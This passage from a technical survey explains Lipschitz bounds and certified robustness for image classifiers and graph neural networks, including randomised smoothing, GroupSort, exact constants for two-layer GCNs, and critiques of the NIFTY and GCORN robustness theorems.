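Randomised smoothing, the main alternative, certifies larger radii but takes far more computation. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of the input and returns the class with the most votes. If the top two classes have vote shares p₁ and p₂, the certified radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is 0.64. Smoothing also gives a Lipschitz certificate, because applying Φ⁻¹ to a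 smoothed vote share gives a function with Lipschitz constant at most 1/σ. This bound holds for any classifier. In 2022 Carlini and co-workers used smoothing to certify 71 per cent accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5, far above BRONet's 21.6 per cent at 0.42. However, the vote shares are estimates, so each certificate has a small chance of being wrong, typically up to 0.1 per cent. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) uses 10,000 noise samples per image and gives 100,000 as the usual number in earlier work. For segmentation, Massena and colleagues found Lipschitz certificates to be about 600 times faster. Smoothing is therefore the better choice when certified accuracy matters most and there is time for the extra computation, but a Lipschitz network is preferable if predictions must be fast or the guarantee must hold with certainty.

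### What a 1-Lipschitz network can represent

In principle, limiting the Lipschitz constant does not reduce clean accuracy, because dividing any network's scores by its Lipschitz constant gives a 1-Lipschitz function that predicts the same classes. The limit restricts which margins are possible, and some architectures cannot reach all the margins it allows.

For example, a ReLU network whose weight matrices have spectral norm at most 1 cannot represent |x| exactly. The formula |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) needs first and last layers with spectral norm √2. Scaling both norms down to 1 gives |x|/2, which has half the slope and half the margin. To have slope 1 or −1 everywhere, the network must preserve the size of every input change. A ReLU unit that switches off removes its part of the change, so every unit the change reaches must stay on for both positive and negative x. That would make the network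 linear, so it could not represent |x|.

In 2019, Anil, Lucas and Grosse solved this problem with GroupSort, an activation that divides the units of a layer into groups and sorts the values within each group. With groups of two, (3, 1, −2, 5) becomes (3, 1, 5, −2). Sorting only rearranges values, so it preserves the length of a vector, and it never moves two vectors further apart. A network with GroupSort can compute |x| exactly using two linear layers of spectral norm 1. The first layer maps x to (x/√2, −x/√2), sorting gives (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2), and the last layer subtracts the second value from the first and divides by √2.

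LipNeXt uses absolute values to get the same effect as sorting pairs. Hu and colleagues rotate a pair (a, b) to ((a − b)/√2, (a + b)/√2), take the absolute value of the first entry and rotate back, which gives the maximum and minimum of a and b. LipNeXt already learns orthogonal matrices, which can include these rotations, so taking absolute values of half the channels is as expressive as sorting. In their experiments, taking absolute values of three-quarters of the channels worked slightly better than either method, with 73.2 per cent certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255, compared with 72.7 per cent for sorting.

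Anil and co-workers also proved that GroupSort networks can approximate any Lipschitz function with the same constant as closely as required on a closed and bounded set. For any two inputs, and any pair of output values that the Lipschitz limit allows, some such network produces those values. The maximum and minimum of two such networks can also be written as such networks, so the proof can combine networks that are each correct at two points into an approximation of the whole function. However, the theorem uses the maximum norm, and Brau and colleagues note that it does not carry over directly to Euclidean distance, which most certificates use.

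With a residual connection, ReLU can also represent |x| without loss, as −x + 2·ReLU(x). This is the one-input SLL layer with its sign reversed. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb proved in 2025 that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function on a closed and bounded set. This result supports using residual layers such as SLL. The proof covers functions with a single output, which is enough for classification with two classes. Brau and colleagues know of no such result for several outputs.

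These theorems do not specify how large a network must be. In 2021, Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved a lower limit on the Lipschitz constant that depends on network size, which they called a universal law of robustness. It applies to networks that fit noisy training labels more closely than the true function would. Suppose there are n training points in d dimensions, scaled to a length of about 1 and spread roughly like high-dimensional Gaussian data, and the network has p parameters of moderate size. Its Lipschitz constant must then be at least of order √(nd/p). About n parameters can be enough to fit the labels, but keeping the constant close to 1 takes about nd, or d times as many.

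For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 images of 3,072 values, nd is about 150 million. This is at most a rough guide to the necessary size, because the law leaves out constant factors, real images vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent directions, and the law does not apply to a network that does not fit label noise. The LipNeXt results show that size helps when there are enough data. On 400 ImageNet classes, widening a 32-layer network from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9 to 30.0 per cent. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, increasing the network from 64 to 256 million parameters improved certified accuracy at radius 36/255 but lowered it at 108/255 from 45.9 to 43.3 per cent. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to robust overfitting, in which margins grow on the training images but not on new ones.

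### Accuracy, robustness and the amount of data

Several results suggest that accuracy and robustness conflict. With one billion parameters, LipNeXt has a clean accuracy of 55.9 per cent on ImageNet when trained for radius 36/255 but only 40.2 per cent when trained for radius 1. Among the networks in the table trained without generated images, AOL has the highest certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 108/255 but the lowest clean accuracy. Prach and Lampert found that CIFAR-10 images can be classified well using directions along which the data vary very little. A robust classifier has to ignore the information in these directions, which an ordinary classifier can use, because a tiny disturbance can overwrite it.

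None of this shows that a classifier cannot be both accurate and robust. Suppose two classes A and B are always at least 2r apart. Let d_A(x) and d_B(x) be the distances from x to the nearest point of each class, and define

F(x) = (d_B(x) − d_A(x))/2.

Each distance is 1-Lipschitz, so F is too. The sign of F gives the correct class. At any point of either class, the absolute value of F is at least r, so every such point has a certified radius of at least r. Accuracy and a certified radius of r must conflict only if the classes are closer than 2r. Prach and Lampert add that people usually classify images accurately and are unaffected by small changes, which suggests that a suitable classifier exists for ordinary photographs.

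If such classifiers exist, the difficulty must be in finding them, and one explanation is the loss. Béthune and co-workers argued in 2022 that 1-Lipschitz networks can have decision boundaries as complex as those of ordinary networks, and that the loss settings determine the balance between clean accuracy and large margins. The effects of the offset and temperature support this view. But these effects only explain why training favours one goal over the other, not why networks fall short of both.

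Prach and Lampert prove that learning a classifier that is both accurate and robust can take an unrealistic number of examples, even when a robust classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn. In their construction, the first d − 1 coordinates of each input are randomly 1 or −1, and an arbitrary rule assigns a label of 1 or −1 to every combination of them. The last coordinate is the label multiplied by a tiny number δ.

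Reading the sign of the last coordinate gives perfect accuracy, but a disturbance of size δ can set that coordinate to zero. A robust classifier therefore has to use the rule, which is arbitrary, so the training data show it only for the combinations they contain. For 50,000 examples, the proof uses 23 coordinates, so there are 2²² (about 4.2 million) combinations, and the examples cover at most 1.2 per cent of them. On the rest, no learning method can do better than guessing, on average over all possible rules. The average robust accuracy of any method is therefore below 51 per cent, even though a perfect robust classifier exists.

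Real labels do not follow arbitrary rules, so the theorem shows only that robustness can require far more data, not that it does for photographs. More direct evidence comes from Prach and Lampert's experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where larger training sets reliably gave higher robust accuracy. The robust architectures could also fit their training images robustly, so the problem on these small data sets was poor generalisation, not limited capacity. Brau and colleagues summarise the CIFAR-10 result as a gain of about 5 points of certified robust accuracy for each doubling of the training set.

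Generated images help, but much less than this rule would suggest. Adding them raised the certified accuracy of the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt on CIFAR-10 from 73.2 to 79.2 per cent at 36/255 and from 43.3 to 54.9 per cent at 108/255. The generated set contains about 4 million images, compared with 50,000 real ones. At 5 points per doubling, this increase of more than six doublings would add over 30 points and take the first figure above 100 per cent. Either the gains level off or a generated image helps much less than a new real one, and these figures don't show which. On ImageNet, 2 million generated images raised BRONet's certified accuracy at 36/255 by 3.1 points.

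## Bounding a graph network when only node features change

If we have a Lipschitz bound for a graph network, a margin certifies its prediction in the same way as an image classifier's. The simplest case is a fixed graph with changing node features. In a citation network, for example, nodes are papers, edges are citations, and the features record which words each paper contains. An attacker who can edit the text but not the reference lists changes the feature matrix X but not the aggregation matrix S.

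### The bound for one layer

A graph convolution layer computes ReLU(SXW), where S combines the features of neighbouring nodes and W mixes the features within each node. The Euclidean length of X is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. To treat the layer like an ordinary one, stack the columns x₁, x₂, … of X into one long vector, vec(X). The first column of SXW is

w₁₁Sx₁ + w₂₁Sx₂ + …,

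and the other columns follow the same pattern, so

vec(SXW) = (Wᵀ ⊗ S) vec(X).

The Kronecker product Wᵀ ⊗ S is the matrix formed by replacing each entry of Wᵀ with that entry times S. With n nodes, d input features and h output features, it has nh rows and nd columns.

Its spectral norm is exactly ‖S‖·‖W‖. It cannot be larger, because multiplying by S stretches each column of X by at most ‖S‖, and multiplying by W stretches each row by at most ‖W‖. To reach this value, let p be the unit vector that S stretches most and q the unit vector for which qᵀW is longest. For X = pqᵀ, the result is (Sp)(qᵀW), which has length ‖S‖·‖W‖. Since ReLU never increases distances,

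Lip(layer) ≤ ‖S‖·‖W‖.

Computing this bound takes two small calculations and doesn't require the large matrix. For three nodes in a line with self-loops, ‖S‖ is 1 + √2, or about 2.41.

Frobenius norms give a much looser bound than spectral norms. *On the Importance of Sampling in Training GCNs* (2021) bounds the same layer by the product of the Frobenius norms of S and W. In a ring of 2,708 nodes where every node averages its own features with those of its two neighbours, S has a spectral norm of 1 but a Frobenius norm of about 30. Over two layers, S alone makes the Frobenius bound about 900 times larger. The paper uses its bound to analyse how training on sampled nodes converges, where a loose constant matters less than in a certificate.

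Many layers give a node's own features separate weights, as in XW_self + SXW_agg. Adding the norms gives the bound ‖W_self‖ + ‖S‖·‖W_agg‖. If S is symmetric, the layer's exact norm is the largest norm of W_self + λW_agg over the eigenvalues λ of S, because S multiplies each coordinate by one eigenvalue in the basis of its eigenvectors. The norm of W_self + λW_agg is a convex function of λ, so only the smallest and largest eigenvalues need checking. On the ring, the eigenvalues run from −1/3 to 1. With W_self = 1 and W_agg = −1, the exact norm is 4/3, whereas adding the norms gives 2.

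*Robust Graph Neural Networks via Probabilistic Lipschitz Constraints* (2021) applies the same idea to graph filters, which combine several powers of S, as in h₀I + h₁S + h₂S². The filter multiplies the part of the features along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by H(λ) = h₀ + h₁λ + h₂λ², so its Lipschitz constant is the largest |H(λ)| over the eigenvalues of S.

### Aggregation rules on a star graph

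How much S magnifies a change depends on how each node combines its neighbours' features. If each node sums them, S is the adjacency matrix. Averaging divides each row of that matrix by the node's degree, which is its number of neighbours. Symmetric normalisation divides the entry for each edge by the square root of the product of the degrees at its two ends. Kipf and Welling's graph convolutional network (GCN), the standard example of a graph network, uses symmetric normalisation after adding self-loops.

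A star graph shows how different these rules are. It has one hub joined to 100 leaves, with no self-loops. Suppose each node has one feature and W = 1.

| Aggregation rule | Weight of each leaf in the hub's result | Weight of the hub in each leaf's result | Gain in Euclidean norm | Gain in maximum norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Average | 1/100 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Symmetric normalisation | 1/10 | 1/10 | 1 | 10 |

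When a hub sums the features of its 100 leaves, raising each leaf's feature by 1 raises the hub's by 100. This input change has a maximum norm of 1 and a Euclidean norm of 10, so the gain is 100 in the maximum norm and 10 in the Euclidean norm.

Averaging prevents this build-up at the hub, but it does not stop a change at the hub from spreading to the leaves. If only the hub's feature rises by 1, the outputs at all 100 leaves rise by 1, so the output change has a Euclidean norm of 10 but a maximum norm of 1.

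Under symmetric normalisation, raising the hub by 1 raises each leaf by only 0.1, and the vector of leaf changes has length 1. But raising every leaf by 1 raises the hub by 10.

None of the three rules has a gain of 1 in both norms, so the aggregation rule and the norm must be chosen together. If an attacker can make a small change at every node, the maximum norm describes the threat and averaging is the safer rule. If the attacker's total change across all nodes is limited instead, the Euclidean norm and symmetric normalisation fit better. On any graph with at least one edge, not only the star, symmetric normalisation has a spectral norm of 1 and averaging has a maximum-norm gain of 1.

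A network that makes one prediction for the whole graph also needs a pooling step. Averaging over n nodes has a gain of 1/√n in the Euclidean norm and 1 in the maximum norm, while summing has gains of √n and n, respectively.

In *The Expressive Power of Random-Feature MPNNs Across Graph Sizes*, Nerem, Black and colleagues (2026) bound the effect of feature changes measured by their maximum over nodes. They prove that, for fixed depth and weights, a ReLU graph network that pools by averaging has a Lipschitz bound independent of the graph's size under either of two conditions. Each node must take the average, maximum or minimum over its neighbours, or divide their sum by the number of nodes in the graph. In one dimension, the reason is that if no neighbour's value changes by more than δ, neither does their average or their maximum. Networks that use plain sums have such a bound only on graphs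 of limited degree.

A bound that holds for graphs of every size also restricts what the network can compute. Nerem and colleagues study networks that use random node features to help tell nodes apart and average their output over the random draws. They prove that no family of such networks with size-independent bounds can approximate every bounded function of a graph across all sizes.

### Several layers, and one node at a time

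For L layers, the composition rule gives the product bound

Lip(f) ≤ ‖S‖ᴸ · ‖W₁‖ ⋯ ‖W_L‖.

The product bound counts the graph's largest gain again at every layer, even if no change can grow that much twice. On the star with averaging, the first layer spreads a change at the hub to all the leaves. In the second layer, the hub averages the leaves and each leaf copies the hub. Two rounds of averaging have a Euclidean gain of 1, whereas the product bound is 100.

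Following the changes node by node gives a better bound. Let uⱼ be the Euclidean length of the change in node j's features. By the triangle inequality, one layer changes node i by at most ‖W‖ Σⱼ |Sᵢⱼ| uⱼ. Repeating this for every layer shows that the change at node i in the output is at most

‖W₁‖ ⋯ ‖W_L‖ · Σⱼ (|S|ᴸ)ᵢⱼ uⱼ,

where |S| contains the absolute values of the entries of S. If S has no negative entries, ‖Sᴸ‖ can therefore replace ‖S‖ᴸ in the product bound. This makes no difference for a symmetric S, but for averaging on the star it lowers the two-layer bound by a factor of 100.

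The same inequality bounds each node separately, which is more useful for classifying nodes. The output at node i changes by at most the product of the length of row i of Sᴸ, the weight norms and the length of the whole feature change. With symmetric normalisation on the star, the row lengths after two layers are 1 for the hub and 0.1 for each leaf, so at equal margins a leaf's certified radius is ten times the hub's.

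Recent bounds for more general graph networks also track a change from layer to layer. *Structured Learning on Mapper Representations* (2026) studies graphs that summarise the shape of a data set. Its bound accumulates the change over the message-passing layers and multiplies the total by the Lipschitz constants of the two functions that produce the final prediction. The paper's perturbation experiments edit the graph and measure accuracy, so they do not test how close the bound is to the actual change in output.

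Detering, Grell and Meyer-Brandis (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Global-Local Control of Dynamic Networks*, derive bounds for a network that allocates capital among linked financial institutions. They separate the effect of node features from that of edge weights, so a user can apply the feature part alone when the links are fixed. Both papers prove bounds for wider classes of model, but using these bounds still requires knowing how much each layer can magnify changes in its input.

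### Why a tight constant is hard to compute

All the multi-layer bounds so far multiply the norms of the weight matrices, and this product can be far too high even for an ordinary network. *An Analysis of the Expressiveness of Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2019) restates the known result that the exact Lipschitz constant of a deep network is NP-hard to compute. The same is true of graph networks, because a graph with one node and a self-loop has S = 1, so its layers compute ReLU(XW), just as in an ordinary network.

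The number of hidden neurons also grows with the size of the graph. Cora, a widely used citation data set, has 2,708 papers as nodes, so a two-layer GCN with 16 hidden neurons per node has 43,328 in total. *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) computes a Lipschitz bound by trying every combination of extreme activation slopes, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Each ReLU neuron has two such slopes, so Cora would require about 10¹³⁰⁴³ combinations, compared with 65,536 for a single node.

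LipSDP avoids this enumeration, and *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (2020) uses it to get tighter bounds than the product of spectral norms. But because edges link the nodes, applying LipSDP directly puts every node into one semidefinite program. For Cora, the part of the program's matrix that covers the hidden neurons alone has about 1.9 billion entries, which take up 15 gigabytes at 8 bytes each. If solving time kept growing as it does in the original LipSDP timings, the Cora network would take about two weeks on the same computer, assuming it had enough memory.

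The result would also apply only to that graph, because adding a paper or a citation changes S and therefore the constant. With summing, no finite constant covers all graphs, because a star with k leaves has a gain of √k in Euclidean norm and k in maximum norm. Grohe (2024) encounters a related problem in *The Descriptive Complexity of Graph Neural Networks* when comparing graph networks with logical circuits. Results for feedforward networks do not carry over directly, partly because aggregating over all neighbours can make the values inside the network large.

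### An exact constant for two-layer graph networks

For a two-layer GCN, the number of nodes turns out to be much less of an obstacle. The network computes

f(X) = S · ReLU(SXW₁) · W₂.

Let g(x) = ReLU(xW₁)W₂ be the ordinary network with the same weights, applied to the features x of a single node. Multiplying by S mixes nodes and multiplying by W₂ mixes features, so these two steps can change places. The graph network therefore multiplies X by S, applies g to every node separately, and multiplies by S again. This gives

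Lip(f) ≤ ‖S‖² · Lip(g).

The bound is exact if S is symmetric with no negative entries and the layers have no offsets. Such an S has a non-negative eigenvector p with Sp = ‖S‖p. If each node i has features pᵢx, the output at node i is ‖S‖²pᵢg(x), because ReLU(ca) = c·ReLU(a) for every c ≥ 0. When x changes to x′, the ratio of output change to input change is therefore ‖S‖² times the ratio for g, so Lip(f) is at least ‖S‖² · Lip(g).

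Symmetric normalisation gives ‖S‖ = 1, so a two-layer GCN on Cora has the same Lipschitz constant as its one-node network. That network has 16 hidden units and 1,433 inputs, one for each word Cora uses to describe papers. If the hidden units' weight vectors are linearly independent, all 2¹⁶ = 65,536 activation patterns occur. The exact constant is then the largest spectral norm among the small matrices for these patterns, which an ordinary computer can find quickly.

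This is a global constant, and the worst case in the proof gives all nodes the same features up to scale. The features of real papers differ by more than scale, so the local constant around them may be much smaller. Finding it is harder because each node can have its own activation pattern, so the calculation must again account for all 43,328 neurons.

With three or more layers, S appears between two ReLUs and can no longer be separated from the weights. LipSDP can still be applied to the units of a single node if each hidden unit has the same multiplier at every node. Multiplying the resulting bound by ‖S‖ᴸ gives a valid bound for the graph network.

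To prove this, we rescale S to a spectral norm of 1. With shared multipliers, the LipSDP expression is convex in S, and every square matrix with a spectral norm of at most 1 is an average of orthogonal matrices, so we only need to check orthogonal S. An orthogonal S only rotates the node coordinates, and undoing the rotation layer by layer leaves a sum of one-node expressions, none of which is positive. The resulting program does not grow with the graph, but sharing the multipliers can make its bound looser than the full program's best bound.

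### Linear networks and non-negative weights

If a graph network has no activations, its layers combine into f(X) = SᴸXW₁⋯W_L. By the Kronecker formula, its exact constant in Euclidean distance is

‖Sᴸ‖ · ‖W₁⋯W_L‖.

The earlier two-unit example has weights W₁ = diag(2, 1) and W₂ equal to the column (1, 3). With these weights, two layers on the star with averaging have a Lipschitz constant of √13, about 3.61, while the product bound is 632.

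The same formula is exact for a ReLU network if neither S nor any weight matrix has a negative entry. Each entry of the network's Jacobian sums the contributions of all paths from one input feature to one output score, and each path contributes the product of the weights along it. Switching off a hidden unit removes the paths through it, which cannot raise any entry of the Jacobian because no path has a negative contribution.

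Let K be the Jacobian with all units active and J the Jacobian for any other pattern, so that 0 ≤ J ≤ K entry by entry. For any vector v, let |v| be the vector of its absolute values. Then

‖Jv‖ ≤ ‖J|v|‖ ≤ ‖K|v|‖ ≤ ‖K‖·‖v‖.

No activation pattern therefore gives a Jacobian with a larger norm than K. Large enough positive features switch on every unit with a positive path from the inputs, even if some offsets are negative, and the remaining units don't depend on the features. The Jacobian equals K at such features, so the Lipschitz constant is exactly ‖K‖ = ‖Sᴸ‖·‖W₁⋯W_L‖. The argument also works in other p-norms, because they too depend only on the entries' absolute values and never decrease when one of those values grows.

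*Lipschitz Certificates for Layered Network Structures Driven by Averaged Activation Operators* (Combettes and Pesquet, 2019) proves the upper bound for feedforward networks with activations that act on each entry separately. In that paper, "a Lipschitz constant" means any valid bound, so proving that the bound is exact also requires showing that the all-active pattern occurs.

The difference matters for another class of networks their theorem covers, in which flipping the signs of some hidden units makes all the weights non-negative. The earlier example ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) belongs to this class, and the formula gives 2 for it instead of 1.

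Like the original LipSDP paper, *An Analysis of the Expressiveness of Deep Neural Network Architectures* wrongly treats the norm of the product of the weight matrices as a lower bound on the true Lipschitz constant. It cites Combettes and Pesquet for this, but they prove only that their own bounds cannot fall below that norm.

Exactness also depends on the activation acting on each entry separately. Sorting does not, and a network with two inputs gives a counterexample. The network multiplies the input by W₁ = diag(2, 1), sorts the two results with the larger first, and then multiplies by W₂ = diag(1, 2). The product W₂W₁ has norm 2. But when x₂ > 2x₁, sorting swaps the two values and the output is (x₂, 4x₁), so the network's Lipschitz constant is at least 4.

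Non-negative weights considerably limit what the network can compute, because no class score can fall when a feature rises. For example, the network can't lower the score for "biology" when a paper contains the word "compiler". It can only raise the scores of other classes by more.

For weights of mixed sign, Combettes and Pesquet offer a compromise based on the identity ReLU(a) = a/2 + |a|/2. The first half is linear, so its weight matrices can combine before anyone takes a norm. For a two-layer graph network, their formula gives

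½(‖S²‖·‖W₁W₂‖ + ‖S‖²·‖W₁‖·‖W₂‖).

With the two-unit weights and symmetric normalisation, this bound is 4.97, compared with the exact Lipschitz constant of 3.61 and the product bound of 6.32. On 1,000 random three-layer feedforward networks, the corresponding bound averaged 67 per cent of the product bound. Computing the bound for a graph network requires only norms of powers of S and of small weight matrices. The full expression has 2ᴸ⁻¹ terms, but a recursion reduces the work to L(L + 1)/2 products of norms. *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* extends the bound from Euclidean distance to all induced norms, including the maximum norm.

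Another of their results uses the absolute value of every weight. For a graph network, this gives the bound ‖|S|ᴸ‖·‖|W₁|⋯|W_L|‖, which holds for weights of any sign. It can be looser than the product bound. For example, a 16 × 16 orthogonal matrix whose entries are all ¼ or −¼ has norm 1, but the matrix of its absolute values has norm 4. Since both bounds are valid, one can compute both and keep the smaller.

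### Training under a tight constraint

Juvina, Neacșu and colleagues (2024), in *Training Graph Neural Networks Subject to a Tight Lipschitz Constraint*, use graph spectral theory to train networks under a tight Lipschitz bound. They derive expressions for the bound that cover a wide range of graph networks and are efficient enough to evaluate during training. Their method uses matrices smaller than those in earlier methods by a factor of n², where n is the number of nodes.

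On Cora this factor is about 7.3 million. For a layer with 1,433 inputs and 16 outputs per node, the full matrix Wᵀ ⊗ S has about 168 billion entries, whereas W has 22,928. A saving of this size can come from replacing one matrix for all nodes with small matrices for individual eigenvalues, as in the eigenvalue calculation for separate self and neighbour weights.

Their training method is a stochastic projected subgradient algorithm. Each update takes a step that lowers the loss on a sample of the data, then moves the weights to the nearest point that satisfies the Lipschitz limit. A subgradient replaces the gradient where a function has a corner, as ReLU does at zero. The method updates the weights in blocks instead of all at once, which suits a bound that involves products of weights. A limit such as ‖W₁W₂‖ ≤ c is not convex in the two matrices together, but it is convex in either one while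 the other stays fixed.

The nearest permitted weights under such a limit usually have no simple formula, so Juvina and colleagues compute the projection with an accelerated iterative proximal algorithm. Unlike dividing each matrix by its spectral norm, this adds an inner loop to training. But the limit applies to the combined effect of the layers, so one layer can magnify directions that the next one shrinks.

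They test the trained networks on node classification with several data sets and report that the constraint defends effectively against changes to node features. The guarantee assumes that the graph stays the same, whereas most other defences for graph networks deal with changes to the edges. The method is most attractive when the links are reliable but the features are not, as in a social network where the links are friendships and the features come from profiles that users write themselves.

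Other methods also target changes in features, but with different aims. GCORN, described in *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (Abbahaddou, 2025), makes a GCN's weight matrices nearly orthonormal to improve its expected robustness. JacoLip, from *Aligning Relational Learning with Lipschitz Fairness* (Jia, Zhang and Vosoughi, 2024), limits output changes that stem from biased inputs.

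## Regularising a graph network in training

Juvina and colleagues limit a Lipschitz bound for the whole graph network, which takes an inner projection loop at every update. Most other methods need less computation because they control some of the weights, each weight matrix separately, or the network's derivatives at the training inputs. These methods usually improve results in experiments, but their guarantees are less reliable. Two of the theorems behind them are wrong as stated, and one method has a stronger guarantee than its own theorem provides.

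### Normalising part of each layer

Agarwal, Lakkaraju and Zitnik (2021), in *Towards a Unified Framework for Fair and Stable Graph Representation Learning*, introduced NIFTY. It trains a graph network to give a person the same result when a sensitive attribute, such as gender or race, changes and everything else stays the same. They call this counterfactual fairness. Each layer updates the features h_u of node u by

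h_u ← ReLU(W_self h_u + W_agg Σ_v h_v),

where the sum runs over the neighbours v of u.

During training, NIFTY divides every W_self, but not W_agg, by its spectral norm. It also makes altered copies of the graph by adding noise to some attributes, deleting some edges and flipping the sensitive attribute. A second loss term penalises the cosine distance between a node's final features in the original graph and in an altered copy. In the experiments, this similarity loss has a weight of 0.6 and the classification loss a weight of 0.4.

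According to the paper's stability theorem, changing a node's attributes and edges by a distance d moves its final features by at most d times the product of the norms of the self-weights. After normalisation this product is 1. The proof drops the neighbours' term because each edge is unlikely to be deleted, but that does not limit how much the features change when an edge is deleted.

The neighbours' term matters even if no edge changes, because a change at one node spreads to its neighbours and back. One example is a two-layer network on a star graph with 100 leaves, where all weights are 1 and all features are positive. If the hub's feature rises by 1, the hub and every leaf rise by 1 in the first layer. In the second layer, the hub adds its own rise to those of the 100 leaves, so its output rises by 101, while the theorem's limit is 1. Normalising W_agg as well would not help here, since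 its norm is already 1. A valid limit must also account for the sum over neighbours, for example by using a normalised aggregation matrix.

Agarwal and colleagues tested NIFTY on graphs of 1,000 bank clients, 18,876 defendants released on bail and 30,000 credit card holders, with edges between similar people. They measured unfairness as the share of test nodes whose predicted label changes when the sensitive attribute is flipped, and instability as the share whose label changes under random noise. Across five architectures and the three graphs, unfairness fell by 92 per cent on average and instability by 61 per cent. They also tested the two changes separately with a GCN on the graph of defendants. In the table, AUROC is the chance that the classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, and F1 combines precision and recall.

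| Training method | AUROC (%) | F1 (%) | Labels changed by flipping race (%) | Labels changed by noise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GCN | 86.5 | 77.5 | 9.0 | 22.0 |
| Normalisation only | 80.0 | 67.5 | 2.6 | 13.7 |
| Similarity loss only | 84.8 | 76.2 | 1.6 | 14.0 |
| Both | 81.4 | 69.2 | 0.8 | 13.3 |

Lipschitz normalisation and the similarity loss together reduced unfairness by 91 per cent. Agarwal and colleagues cite this fall as evidence for their analysis of normalisation, although it does not isolate normalisation's effect. Normalisation alone reduced unfairness by 71 per cent and lowered F1 by 10 points. The similarity loss alone reduced unfairness more, and AUROC fell by only about a quarter as much. Adding normalisation to the similarity loss lowered unfairness from 1.6 to 0.8 per cent, a difference smaller than the standard deviation of the first figure, and lowered F1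 by another 7 points. On this graph, the similarity loss alone looks like the better choice.

Stability under a flipped attribute also doesn't ensure that groups are treated equally. With GraphSAGE, another common graph network, NIFTY reduced the share of defendants whose predicted label changed when their race attribute was flipped from 6.4 to 0.5 per cent. But the gap between racial groups in the rate of positive predictions rose from 1.8 to 6.4 percentage points. Information about race can also be present in other attributes, which NIFTY does not flip.

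### Near-orthonormal weights

GCORN, which Abbahaddou describes in his thesis, first appeared in *Bounding the Expected Robustness of Graph Neural Networks Subject to Node Feature Attacks* (Abbahaddou, Ennadir and colleagues, 2024). It is a GCN that replaces each weight matrix W by a nearly orthonormal one in every forward pass. It repeats the step

W ← W(I + ½Q + ⅜Q² + …), with Q = I − WᵀW,

cutting the series off after a chosen number of terms. With one term after I, this is the Björck–Bowie step that Parseval networks also use. Unlike the Parseval penalty, this step does not compete with the classification loss, because the network only ever uses the corrected matrix and the optimiser differentiates through the correction. The extra work grows with the cube of the layer's width but does not depend on the size of the graph.

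The paper measures robustness by the probability that a random change of size at most ε to the node features moves the output by more than a threshold τ. For a network with L layers and output changes measured in the maximum norm, its bound on this probability is

‖W₁‖ ⋯ ‖W_L‖ · ε · w/τ,

where the norms are also for the maximum norm. The number w depends on the walks through the graph. A walk is a sequence of steps along edges, and its weight is the product of the entries of S along the way. For each node, one adds up the weights of all walks that start there, and w is the largest of these totals. On the star with symmetric normalisation, 100 one-step walks of weight 1/10 start at the hub, so w is 10 for one-step walks. The total is usually lower in sparse graphs, where a change has fewer routes to follow.

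The theorem counts walks of L − 1 steps, but a worst-case bound needs L steps because each layer adds a step. For a single layer on the star with W = 1, the maximum-norm gain is 10, but the theorem counts walks of zero steps, which have weight 1.

With L-step walks, the numerator is a worst-case limit B on the change in the output, and the bound is B/τ. If B is below τ, no change of size ε can cross the threshold, so the probability is zero. If B is at least τ, the bound is 1 or more and gives no information. The expected-robustness bound is therefore no more informative than the Lipschitz bound it contains.

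Orthonormal weights also do not minimise this bound, because they fix the spectral norm of W but not its maximum-norm value. A 16 × 16 orthogonal matrix whose entries are all ¼ or −¼ has a maximum-norm value of 4. Two layers with such weights contribute a factor of 16 to the bound, compared with 1 for two identity matrices.

GCORN does have a useful guarantee in Euclidean distance. Abbahaddou and colleagues recommend dividing W by its spectral norm before the iteration. The series has only positive coefficients, and its full sum would bring every nonzero singular value to exactly 1, so cutting it off leaves all singular values at or below 1. S has a spectral norm of 1 under symmetric normalisation. A network made only of such layers is therefore 1-Lipschitz in the node features, even if the iteration stops early, provided the norm used in the division is accurate. A node whose top score leads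 the next by M then has a certified radius of M/√2 for the combined feature change over all nodes.

Abbahaddou and colleagues attacked the features of four citation networks and one co-author network, and averaged the results over ten runs. The table gives accuracy on Cora under attack. AirGNN is a defence that adapts how much each node takes from its neighbours. The PGD attack follows the gradient to find a harmful change, and the Nettack attack targets 40 selected nodes.

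| Attack on Cora | GCN (%) | AirGNN (%) | Parseval penalty (%) | GCORN (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, scale 0.5 | 68.4 | 73.5 | 72.9 | 77.1 |
| Gaussian noise, scale 1.0 | 41.7 | 53.7 | 55.3 | 57.6 |
| PGD | 54.1 | 68.2 | 68.6 | 71.1 |
| Nettack | 60.9 | 66.7 | 67.5 | 68.3 |

GCORN had the highest accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations of attack and graph. The Parseval penalty is the most informative comparison because it encourages the same kind of weights by a different method. GCORN's lead over it on Cora ranged from 0.8 to 4.2 points. The lead under Nettack is negligible, because a single target node changes accuracy by 2.5 points. On OGBN-Arxiv, a citation network of computer science papers, PGD barely reduced the accuracy of the ordinary GCN, which was 67.5 per cent compared with GCORN's 68.1.

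The paper also estimates expected robustness directly, by drawing random feature changes and counting how often the output moves too far. GCORN had the lowest failure rate on both Cora and OGBN-Arxiv. This check works for any graph network, but random changes in thousands of dimensions seldom point in the most harmful direction. An attack can therefore still succeed against a network with a low failure rate.

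GCORN is the easiest of these methods to justify when an attacker can edit node features. It limits the Euclidean Lipschitz constant, adds little computation on large graphs and outperformed the alternatives in most tests. Its advantage is less consistent when the attacker changes edges. Under the edge attack Mettack on PubMed, a medical citation network, GCORN had 71.8 per cent accuracy, while GNNGuard, a defence against such attacks, had 84.8 per cent.

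### Individual fairness as a Lipschitz condition

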